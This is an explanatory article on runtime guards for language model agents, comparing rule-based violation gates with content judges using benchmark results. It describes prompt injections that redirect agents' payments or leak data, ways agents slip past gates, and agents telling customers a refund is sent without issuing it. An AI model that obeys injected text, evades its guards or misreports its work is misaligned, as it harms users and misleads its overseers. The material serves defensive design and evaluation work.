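# Runtime Guards for Language Model Agents: Blocking Listed Violations or Judging Content

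## What a runtime guard checks and how its errors are counted

A runtime guard is a component that checks a language model agent's work as it happens and can stop the agent. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund, editing a file, or sending an email. Developers put guards between the agent and the systems it acts on because emails and many payments cannot be taken back.

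Guards come in two broad designs. A *violation gate* blocks an action only if it breaks a listed rule, such as a cap on refunds, and lets everything else through, however poor. A *content judge* reads what the agent wrote or did and estimates whether it is harmful, unauthorised or wrong. The two designs fail in different ways, and their published error rates can measure different things even when they share a name.

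### The agent loop and the places for a check

The agent works in a loop. When a user makes a request, the model proposes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments (for example, a refund tool with an order number and an amount of 60 dollars). Ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the result. The model reads the result, then proposes another call or ends with an answer. The full record of messages, calls and results in one task is called the trajectory.

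A check can run at any point in this loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach checks, called "hooks", to more than thirty events. The four that matter most for guards, all listed in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, occur when the user's prompt arrives, before a tool call, after a tool call, and when the model finishes responding. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses a similar division into input, output and tool guardrails, and adds approvals, which pause the run until a person or a policy accepts or rejects the pending call. Passing the decision to a person is called escalation.

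Where a check runs limits what it can do. A check that runs before a tool call can prevent a payment, but one that runs afterward can only end the turn or tell the agent that something went wrong. Claude Code also allows hooks that run in the background while the agent continues, but these can't block an action because it is over by the time they report. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither checks a refund issued by an agent in the middle. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

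*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many rule-based guards check only the pending call. Such a guard can enforce a limit on a single refund, but a limit on the total paid to one customer in a day requires a record of earlier payments.

### Two questions and four kinds of guard

Runtime checks differ in whether they test for a breach of a listed rule or for bad content, and in whether fixed code or a model carries out the test. All four combinations exist. Practitioners often sort checks by speed instead. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* describes guardrails as typically fast, deterministic checks in the path of the response, built from text patterns, block-lists or lightweight classifiers, while evaluators measure quality afterwards and usually rely on slower models. This is a fair description of common practice,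 but it doesn't separate what a check tests for from what carries out the test.

A guard can use code to check a listed rule. Anthropic's documentation describes a short script that runs before each deletion command. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole folder without asking for confirmation, and denies the call if it finds it. Otherwise, the script returns no decision rather than approving the call, which goes on to the normal permission checks.

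A language model can check a listed rule. Claude Code also accepts rules in plain English, such as "Block any Bash command that reads `.env` files" (files that often hold passwords), and asks a model to check each proposed command against them. The model may recognise a roundabout way of reading the file that a text search would miss. This is still a violation gate, because a foolish command that doesn't read the `.env` files gets through. Some rules leave little choice about how to check them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an imaginary payments assistant with three policies. Code can check two of them exactly, a daily cap per recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. The other policy forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal data.

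Code can judge content without a model. For example, a script can run a project's unit tests when a coding agent declares its task complete, and send the agent back to work if any test fails. The result depends on the quality of the work. "All tests must pass" could itself be called a listed rule, so the border between the two kinds of guard blurs here. The script still belongs with the content judges because the tests stand in for correct code. If wrong code passes every test, the check has failed, whereas a refund cap has not failed when it allows a wrong refund below the cap.

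Some guards use a model to check content. One is Llama Guard, a small language model trained to sort messages into categories of hazard. Another is a Claude Code hook whose prompt tells a model to check whether all tasks are complete before the agent may stop. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticises classifiers like Llama Guard for being insensitive to actions, because their verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding text rather than on the fact that the command is irreversible.

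A guard's product label does not establish which combination it belongs to. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks, accepts either keywords or model classifiers as conditions, so two installations of it may have little in common. The label "rule-based" does not indicate speed either. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for simulated robots and classed three of them as rule-based. AgentSpec, which only matches text and states, added practically no delay per episode. RoboGuard, which uses a language model to adapt its rules to each scene, added 7.59 seconds, and RoboSafe, which has a model reason over every low-level action, added 22.81. Two purpose-trained content classifiers, Llama Guard and one other, took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds.

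### Misses and false blocks

A guard can err in two directions. A *miss* is an action that the guard should have stopped and did not. A *false block* is an acceptable action that the guard stops. The rates are

miss rate = bad actions allowed ÷ all bad actions

false-block rate = acceptable actions blocked ÷ all acceptable actions

The miss rate is a share of violating calls and the false-block rate is a share of acceptable calls, so the two need not add up to 100%. A guard can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking every call, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing every call. A judge that produces a score can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by moving its threshold, so a miss rate means little without the false-block rate.

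*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of model-based monitors, uses the same two fractions but calls the latter a false alarm rate. A false alarm is any warning about acceptable work, and it becomes a false block only if it stops the action. Ray similarly distinguishes a judge's false-alarm rate from the "utility loss" of the gate built on top of it, which is the probability that the gate alters a proposed action that complied with the policy.

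An action that a guard escalates to a person is hard to count as either a catch or a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran 174 text-pattern rules and several model judges over 1,119 labelled actions. Yang counted misses on the 560 actions labelled "block" and false alarms on the 379 labelled "allow", and excluded the 180 labelled "warn" from both counts. The guards could also return "review", which hands the action to a person. The study uses two definitions, one that treats a review as a catch and one that treats it as a miss. For a judge that sent 47 of the 560 "block" actions to review, the choice of definition changes the miss rate by 8.4 percentage points. Across the study, that choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred. The right definition depends on whether someone reads the escalated cases, and Yang had no data on that.

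The phrase "should have stopped" is even more ambiguous, because it can refer to the guard's own rule or to what the user needed. Suppose a customer service agent proposes 100 refunds. Five exceed the company's cap, ten are within the cap but for the wrong amount, and the other 85 are correct. A guard that uses an exact cap rule blocks the five and allows the rest. Another guard uses a content judge, which catches four of the five and six of the ten, but wrongly blocks five of the 85.

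| | Exact cap rule | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above the cap that go out (of 5) | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong amounts within the cap that go out (of 10) | 10 | 4 |
| Right refunds blocked (of 85) | 0 | 5 |
| Miss rate against the cap | 0% | 20% |
| Miss rate against what customers were owed | 67% | 33% |
| False-block rate on right refunds | 0% | 5.9% |

The cap enforces its own rule without error, but judged by what customers were owed, it executes ten wrong refunds, two thirds of the total, because it was designed to block only refunds above the cap. The judge executes five wrong refunds and also refuses five customers who were owed a refund.

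The choice of standard also changes the judge's false-block rate. If an evaluator counts only breaches of the cap as violations, the judge's six correct blocks below the cap become false blocks. By that standard, the judge blocks 11 of 95 acceptable refunds, or 11.6%, about double the rate in the table, although its behaviour is the same.

Each guard decides 90 of the 100 cases correctly, so overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. A company that replaces the cap rule with the judge stops six more refunds of the wrong amount, but it also allows one refund above the cap and angers five customers by blocking valid refunds. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the sums involved, and it isn't if the wrong amounts are off by only a dollar or two.

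### Rare violations and long tasks

Most of what an agent does in ordinary use is presumably acceptable, so even a guard with a low false-block rate can block more acceptable calls than violations. Suppose 50 of 10,000 tool calls are violations, and a guard has a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 1%. The guard blocks 40 violations and, on average, 99.5 of the 9,950 acceptable calls. Only about 29% of its roughly 140 blocks are correct. A person who reviews the blocks and finds that seven in ten were mistakes may well start approving blocked calls without checking them carefully.

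Test sets tend to hide this. AutoMonitor-Bench contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and 1,505 benign ones, a sensible design for estimating both error rates with equal precision. On a set with that balance, the same imaginary guard with the same error rates would be right in nearly 99% of its blocks, because half the cases are violations. If only one call in 200 were a violation, the guard would need a false-block rate of about 0.4% for even half its blocks to be correct.

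Errors also build up over a task. If a guard stops each acceptable call with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a clean task of *H* calls at least once is

1 − (1 − α)^*H*

A guard with a 1% false-block rate would interrupt 39% of clean tasks that take 50 calls, assuming its errors are independent. To interrupt only 5% of them, its false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

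Misses accumulate in the same way. According to Ray, if each call in a task of *H* calls is a violation with probability *q* and the guard has miss rate β, at least one violation gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With the figures above (*q* of 0.5%, β of 20%, 50 calls), that probability is 4.9%, compared with 22% for the same agent without a guard.

Independence is a strong assumption here. A judge that wrongly blocks one harmless command will probably block similar ones, which concentrates the false blocks in fewer tasks. A 1% false-block rate spoils only 1% of clean tasks if the errors fall on every action in those tasks, but 50% if no two errors share a task. Ray adds that the formula does not cover cases where the guard's decisions change what the agent proposes next.

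### Two benchmarks: τ²-bench and AgentDojo

Counting errors action by action doesn't show whether the agent finishes its job. To find out, researchers run the agent in a simulated workplace and measure task success, the share of tasks whose final result meets the requirement. What counts as going wrong differs between two such workplaces, τ²-bench and AgentDojo.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent answers using tools that read and change a company database. The agent must follow a written policy on what it may and may not do. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom support tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this combination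 of domain, tools, database, policy and tasks as the common structure of recent benchmarks of this kind.

τ²-bench scores a task mainly by the state of the database at the end. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the final state must strictly match the expected one, and a further check covers whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. Telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state, for example that the phone has service. This scoring works because the task writers fixed the answer beforehand. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), each instruction in the original τ-bench, from which the retail and airline domains come, has a single correct outcome under the policy. τ²-bench therefore counts errors against what the user needed, and a refund of the wrong amount fails the task even if it breaks no rule.

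An agent can pass the database check even if it skips a confirmation required by the policy, as long as it leaves the right entries in the database. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, so some tasks fail through no fault of the agent or the guard. Barres and colleagues report that the simulated customer's error rate was 40% in the older retail domain and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%.

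*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injections, which are texts planted in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it follow someone else's instructions. The benchmark has four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks in total. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants money sent to another account. Fixed code inspects the environment and the agent's answer to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and separate code checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the scorer because a successful injection might hijack the scorer too.

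AgentDojo reports three figures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. To test a guard, researchers place it in front of the tools, as *StepGuard* (2026) does, and measure attack success and task utility. A fall in benign utility then reflects tasks lost to false blocks, since those runs contain no attack.

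The attack success rate measures a guard's misses less directly, because an attack also fails when the agent ignores the planted text. In Ray's runs with no guard, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 45 of 949 episodes, so even a useless guard would have had an attack success rate below 5%. Some AgentDojo figures do not involve a working agent at all. Ray also had 23 judges score 132 of AgentDojo's instruction strings, made up of users' requests and attackers' goals, as isolated texts with no tool calls attached. This test measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of text apart, but not any effect on the agent's task.

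## How violation gates decide, and what they let through

Suppose a bank's agent can send money for customers, and a violation gate enforces the rule that no customer may send more than 500 dollars to the same recipient in one day. The agent proposes a transfer of 100 dollars to an account that has received 420 dollars since midnight. The gate handles the proposal in four steps.

1. It intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
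2. It reads the call's arguments (the account and the amount) and looks up the recorded state, which here is the day's total for that account.
3. It evaluates the rule. The new total would be 520 dollars, which is over the cap.
4. It refuses the call, and the agent gets an error message instead of a receipt. If the amount had been 80 dollars, the gate would have let the call through and added 80 to the day's total.

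None of these steps checks whether the customer asked for the transfer, so the gate would allow a transfer of 80 dollars to a stranger and refuse one of 100 dollars to the customer's landlord.

The recorded state has to come from a source that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could get past the rule by falsely claiming that the customer had confirmed a payment. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

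A gate also needs a default for when it can't evaluate the rule, for example because the payment record is offline. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) block the action in such cases. With that default, an outage produces false blocks instead of misses.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) separates calls that the system can undo from calls that it can't. Reversible calls, such as a file edit held in memory, go through a buffer that can roll them back. For an irreversible call, the system logs the request, gets a decision, executes the call if it is approved, and logs the outcome. The decision can come from a person or from a rule file that the model can't access. A rule file gives two operators the same decisions on the same requests, so the gate is easy to test before anyone relies on it.

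### A rule in AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce it with a user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the transfer should go ahead without fuss. A transfer to some other Bob, such as a new colleague, should not. Their rule for this case is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
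trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The *check* is a predicate, a true-or-false test. The exclamation mark means "not", so the test is true when the recipient is not a family member. A rule with several predicates takes effect only if all of them are true. The *enforcement* is the response. In this rule, the agent pauses and the user decides whether to allow the transfer.

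AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after an action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run an action the developer chose in advance, or tell the model to re-examine its plan.

The rule is short because it leaves the check on the recipient to `is_to_family_member`, a function that a developer (or a language model) has to write separately. If the function compares the recipient's account number with a list of verified accounts, it gives an exact answer. If it compares first names, the rule allows the transfer to the colleague called Bob. Wang and colleagues also mention a predicate for emails called `contains_sensitive_info`, which can't be decided for every email by checking a list. A reader who sees only the rule can't tell whether it relies on a lookup or a guess.

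### From written policy to executable rule

Most companies write their policies in prose for employees, so someone has to turn each clause into a test on particular tools and arguments before a gate can enforce it. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) gives the example of a smart-home agent with the instruction "before unlocking, confirm that the resident is home". As prose, this is only advice that the model can fail to follow. Once compiled, it becomes a condition on the home's recorded state, and software outside the model checks that condition whenever an unlock command arrives.

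*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) illustrates the translation with a rule for an in-car assistant, which must close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model first splits the policy into rules, each with one condition and one remedy. Another pass fills in a fixed form with slots for the tool that reads the window positions, a pattern for the names of the relevant fields, the comparison ("greater than"), the threshold (20), and a template for the required call. If the driver's window is 35% open, the template yields a call that closes it. The assistant compiles its rules at the first turn of each conversation, so a person has little chance to review them.

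Mondl and colleagues translate the policy text into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services, before deployment. A program first uses the tool definitions to build a schema, which lists the actions that rules can refer to and the data available about each. A language model then drafts rules from the policy text, and two "critics" check the draft.

- The *hard critic* is conventional software. It looks for syntax errors, references to things that are not in the schema, rules that can have no effect, and rules that contradict each other. It sends errors back to the model for up to three more attempts.
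- The *soft critic* is another language model, which compares the draft with the original policy and grades how well the meaning survived.

Only the soft critic checks whether the rules match the policy's meaning, and it can be wrong. A gate that never consults a model while the agent works may therefore still depend on a judgement a model made before deployment. This is better than relying on a new judgement for every call, because a person can read the finished rules and correct them.

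Automatic checks on form also have a theoretical limit. Ray proves that no program can determine, for every rule, whether it can ever fire if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A more restricted language, in which totals only grow and rules compare them only with fixed limits, avoids this problem. It can still express spending caps and bans that start when a user revokes access.

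### Which policies a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's theory concerns gates that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't reverse it afterwards. It defines two properties that such a gate should have:

- **Soundness.** Whatever the agent proposes, the gate never lets it carry out a sequence of actions that the policy forbids.
- **Transparency.** If everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate does not block or change any of it.

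A gate with both properties has zero misses and, for an agent that follows the policy, zero false blocks. This claim is stronger than a perfect score on a test set because it covers every possible sequence of proposals.

Ray proves that a gate can have both properties only if the policy is a *safety property*, a rule whose every breach can be established from a finite record of the agent's actions, whatever it does next. The daily cap is a safety property because the breach is complete once a transfer takes the total above 500 dollars. The gate can therefore enforce the cap by refusing that transfer, without refusing any earlier ones. Refusing a call never breaches such a rule, because a blocked call has no effect on the outside world.

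The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because an agent that has paid without confirming might still confirm later. If the gate blocks a payment that the agent would have confirmed, it has interfered with compliant behaviour and is not transparent. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it has let a violation through and is not sound. No gate can rule out both errors, because the two cases look identical when it has to decide. The general proof applies the same reasoning at every step. If each beginning of a forbidden sequence is also the beginning of some permitted sequence, transparency forces the gate to allow each action in turn, and so to allow the whole forbidden sequence.

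An older class of monitors, called edit automata, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, if the payment can wait. An ordinary gate can't enforce the rule even with a deadline. "Confirm within 24 hours" makes a breach detectable at a definite time, but the breach occurs when the time runs out, and there is no action for the gate to refuse. A company can often require the confirmation first instead. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing unconfirmed payments.

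A gate can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and the relevant facts to detect a breach. The three policies of Ray's imaginary payments assistant differ in the memory and facts they require.

| Policy | What the gate must know | Can code establish it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than a fixed sum per day | A running total for each recipient and day, with the date from a trusted clock | Yes |
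| Nothing goes out after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
| No personal data goes to unapproved recipients | Whether the recipient is on the approved list, and whether the message contains personal data | Only the recipient |

The personal data policy is also a safety property, because the breach is complete once the email is sent. The gate could enforce it as exactly as it enforces the cap if it had a perfectly reliable way to detect personal data, but none exists. A text pattern can find a phone number, but it won't catch a sentence that identifies a patient by her job and her village. The gate therefore depends on a judge, and when the judge misses personal data, the gate lets the email through.

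Saying that a gate makes no errors therefore means that it correctly applies the rule as written to the facts it is given. Ray states the guarantee in these terms and doesn't claim that the resulting behaviour is safe in any wider sense. The result is a mathematical proof without experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often real rules and facts are right. It covers a gate that passes decisions to people only if those people never approve a breach.

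### Where errors still come from

**The rule mistranslates the policy.** In one of Yu and colleagues' drafts, a rule meant to require user authentication before any action also blocked the lookups needed for authentication. An error like this is easy to notice because the agent can't do anything. A rule that is too lenient is more dangerous because everything appears to work.

There is little solid evidence on how often translations go wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing correct specifications is the bottleneck for the approach. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Translations for gates may be correct more often, because a PDDL description has to set out a whole planning problem, while a refund cap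 is a single comparison. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty of evidence.

A gate can miss a violation because no rule covers it. One team wrote an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records and hand-coded guards for 23 of the rules. The team found no unsafe runs with those guards in place, but it counted only breaches of the same 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues later replayed the 300 guarded runs against a broader set of generated rules, which would have blocked 167 of them. Not all 167 runs necessarily broke the policy. The generated rules would have stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not how many of the blocked changes were proper. Some of the missing rules may have been too strict to use.

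Other clauses can't be written as tool rules. Cedar can deny a tool call, but it can't stop an agent from telling a patient something the policy forbids.

A rule can list what is permitted or what is forbidden, and that choice determines which kind of error an omission causes. Wang and colleagues give a household robot a list of objects onto which it may pour water, such as houseplants. If the developer forgets an object, the robot refuses a harmless request. Anthropic's `rm -rf` script uses a list of forbidden commands, so a forgotten command gets through. For irreversible actions, a list of what is permitted is usually better, if it is practical to write one.

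**The gate does not cover a tool.** A gate on the refund tool does not stop refunds that the agent makes by writing directly to the payments database. Toyoda, Leung and U write in *guardscope* (2026) that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, and may decide wrongly even on those.

**The recorded state is wrong or out of date.** Some agents propose several calls at once. If two transfers of 60 dollars arrive together and the gate looks up the total of 420 dollars for both before it records either, both pass, and the recipient ends up with 540 dollars. The gate can prevent this by reserving the amount when it allows a call, but it then has to release the reservation if the payment fails. Cedar keeps no memory between decisions, so other software has to store the history and handle this problem.

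Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what wrong state does to a gate. Their agents worked through project plans in which some steps depended on others, while a simulated user asked for steps out of order and cancelled one midway. The gate kept a record of each step and refused any step that was finished, cancelled or still waiting on another. An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no mistake in any of its 44 turns. With the normal record, 98% of episodes succeeded. The researchers then corrupted the record at random by flipping "done" marks and deleting dependencies:

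| Average corruptions per episode | Episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None added | 98% |
| About 0.8 | 72% |
| About 1.9 | 41% |
| About 6.5 | 6% |

A single false "done" mark was enough to make an episode fail, because the gate then refused a step that the user still needed. Success was scored by whole episode, so the decline would look smaller if the researchers had counted individual steps. The gate applied its rule correctly throughout, and all of the added failures came from errors in the facts it was given.

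### What passes by design

Even if the rules are correct and complete, the gate covers every tool, and the state is up to date, three kinds of bad work get through while the gate is working as designed.

**Wrong content can go to a permitted target.** A rule that only restricts who may receive an email lets a quote with the wrong price reach an approved customer. Metere acknowledges the same gap in a method for auditing gates. The method compares the log of approved actions with the changes that occurred, matching them by operation and target. If the agent gets approval to add one line to a file and then adds a different line, the audit passes. Metere's remedy is a separate content check on top of the gate.

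**The agent can still choose the wrong permitted action.** When a user's request in Zhang and colleagues' study named two permitted steps, the gate let the agent carry out whichever it picked. They write that the gate "decides eligibility, not intent". An attacker can exploit this. A gate that permits payments to anyone in the account's history will also permit a payment that a prompt injection has redirected to a known payee, as happened in a few of Yu and colleagues' tests.

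Developers can narrow the gap with a stricter rule. Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate that refused every step except the one the user had just requested. In a version of the test with real tools, this raised a smaller model's success from 88% to 96%. However, the rule depends on a language model to work out from the request which step the user meant. The plans in this test used standard wording, which made that easy. When the model misreads the request, the gate makes the same kind of error as a content judge. On PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent must recognise from free text when a task is due, a gate that enforced the model's reading refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct.

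**A required step may never happen.** An agent can tell a customer that the refund is on its way without calling the refund tool, which leaves the gate with no call to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues found that most errors remaining with their gate in place were omissions. Of 68 omissions by their larger model, the gate caused 35 by refusing steps that it had wrongly recorded as blocked. In another 17, the agent declined a step that the system had told it to carry out, and in 16 it attempted the step with a wrong code or order number. More accurate state would have prevented the 35 false blocks, but no gate could have made the agent perform the other 33 steps correctly.

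There are two partial remedies for omissions. A rule can treat finishing the task as an action and block it until the refund tool has returned a receipt. The gate can then catch the omission, but the agent may still fail to issue the refund, or may issue one for the wrong amount in order to finish. The system can also carry out the missing step itself, using a predefined action like those in AgentSpec. This works when the facts on record fully determine the step. The windows' positions determine which ones the car should close, but the system can't calculate how much a customer is owed just from the fact that no refund was issued.

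## What violation gates catch and what they cost

In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a single forbidden database change can fail a task, because the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one. A gate that blocks the change can therefore raise task success as well as prevent a violation. The effect on success depends on what the agent does next and how often the gate blocks changes that the task needs.

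### Silent errors in an airline database

The benchmark's tool for cancelling a reservation checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the fare, booking time or insurance rules out a cancellation. Those rules appear only in the agent's instructions. If the agent overlooks one, the tool returns no error and the agent may report success, so an operator who reads the conversation sees no sign of the mistake. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of their cheaper agent's failures were wrong final states with no tool error.

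Before each write, four short Python checks read the proposed arguments and the database, without changing either. One check blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow. The others block changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that break the allowance rules, and writes to a record that the agent has not yet read. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If the agent should have refused a cancellation, the block leaves the booking in place and the task can still succeed.

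Reddy and colleagues ran a GPT-4o-mini agent five times on each of the 50 airline tasks, with and without the checks. The checks raised success from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain with a 95% interval of 4 to 21 points. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same result, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the five-run experiment, the share of tasks on which every run succeeded rose from 8% to 26%, which matters more to a company whose agent gets one attempt per customer.

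Most of the gain came from the tasks in which a check blocked something:

| Tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 in which a check blocked a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 in which no check did | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The change in the second row could be chance. In the first row, two thirds of the runs still failed with the checks in place, because a block keeps a wrong entry out of the database but doesn't supply the right one. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs.

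The checks helped most in a task where the simulated customer lies about the booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The cancellation check reads the booking time from the database, so the lie doesn't affect its result.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. It still attempted writes that the checks blocked in 43 of 250 runs. The evidence for this gain is weaker because its interval starts at 0.4 points and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment.

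The gain disappears where the tools already enforce the policy. τ²-bench's retail tools return an error for many forbidden calls, so a gate mostly duplicates existing checks. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs without a gate to 37 with one. The difference could be chance, although part of it came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool calling, a gate never fired in 200 cases.

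The airline result is limited because Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline policy and tested them on tasks about the same policy, with no tasks held out. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much. The gain may also have come from the reasons returned with each block, which identify the rule the agent was about to break.

### Which checks were right

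Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked write with the benchmark's reference solution, counting the block as correct if the solution omits that write and as false if the solution includes it. The audit covers a fifth check, on basic economy fares, which they had left out of the main set.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
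| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

Of the 320 blocks, 63 were false, and 40 of those came from the baggage check. The audit measured the share of blocks that were correct. Calculating a false-block rate would also require a count of the acceptable writes that the checks allowed.

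Reddy and colleagues credit nearly the whole 12-point gain to the cancellation check. It is the only check whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only 2 points. They report no intervals for the differences in the last column, so some may be noise. The passenger check was right all nine times, yet success was higher without it.

A false block also does more harm in some checks than in others. An agent stopped by the read-before-writing check can look up the record and repeat the call, so it loses only a step or two. If the baggage check misapplies the allowance, repeating the call doesn't help, because the check will block the same correct call again.

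### Rules combined with a verified plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan as well as refusals, because a refusal only shows the agent what it may not do. A language model writes the plan as a small program with steps, branches and tool calls. A program verifier checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules, and sends errors back to the model for repair. While the agent works, a monitor enforces the same rules on each proposed call. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan for another route.

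The rules can refer to earlier calls and to where a value came from. One airline rule allows a cancellation only after a call has confirmed that the customer has not flown any part of the same reservation. Another requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, so the agent can't invent one. The verifier also checks that every successful path in the plan includes certain duties that a gate can't enforce by refusing calls, such as reading a file back after writing to it.

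He and colleagues tested four models on the airline and retail tasks, with one attempt per task. In the table, "finished" means the benchmark accepted the result, and "clean" means the agent also broke none of the written rules.

| Model | Airline, no guard: finished / clean | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no guard: finished / clean | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% / 34.0% | 60.0% | 27.2% / 20.2% | 35.1% |
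| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% / 28.0% | 62.0% | 37.7% / 34.2% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% / 30.0% | 70.0% | 38.6% / 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% / 52.0% | 88.0% | 53.5% / 46.5% | 90.4% |

One figure per benchmark is enough for Soteria because it recorded no violations with any model. This result is less informative than it looks because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules, and He and colleagues scored violations with the same rules. A working monitor would therefore score 100% even if the rules were incomplete. They also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The share of tasks finished is better evidence because the benchmark's own scorer determines it. Agents guarded by Soteria finished a larger share of tasks than unguarded agents in all eight comparisons.

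The verified plan seems to matter a good deal here. He et al. also tested two rule-based monitors without one, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. With each monitor, the agent finished fewer tasks than it did unguarded in six of the eight comparisons. Some of the gaps were a single task, but with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail, the agent finished 44.7% of tasks under AgentSpec and 35.1% under Agent Behavioral Contracts, compared with 53.5% with no guard. This fits the explanation that gates can add little on retail because the tools there already refuse many forbidden calls.

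A separate experiment on the airline tasks measured what the monitor adds once the agent has a plan. For GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor removed 12 violations and raised the share of tasks finished from 54% to 60%, or three more tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, it removed 22 violations and left the share at 62%. He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their rules from the effect of the guidance.

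Soteria adds cost because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without a guard. Agents also finished fewer tasks with Soteria in some settings. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file-handling jobs, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the tasks without a guard and 18.6% with Soteria. In more than half of its unguarded successes, the model broke a rule, such as the one about reading files back, so whether the guard was worth using there depends on how much those rules matter.

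### Violations made of permitted steps

Some violations can't be detected from any single call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a gate that checks only the call would allow it.

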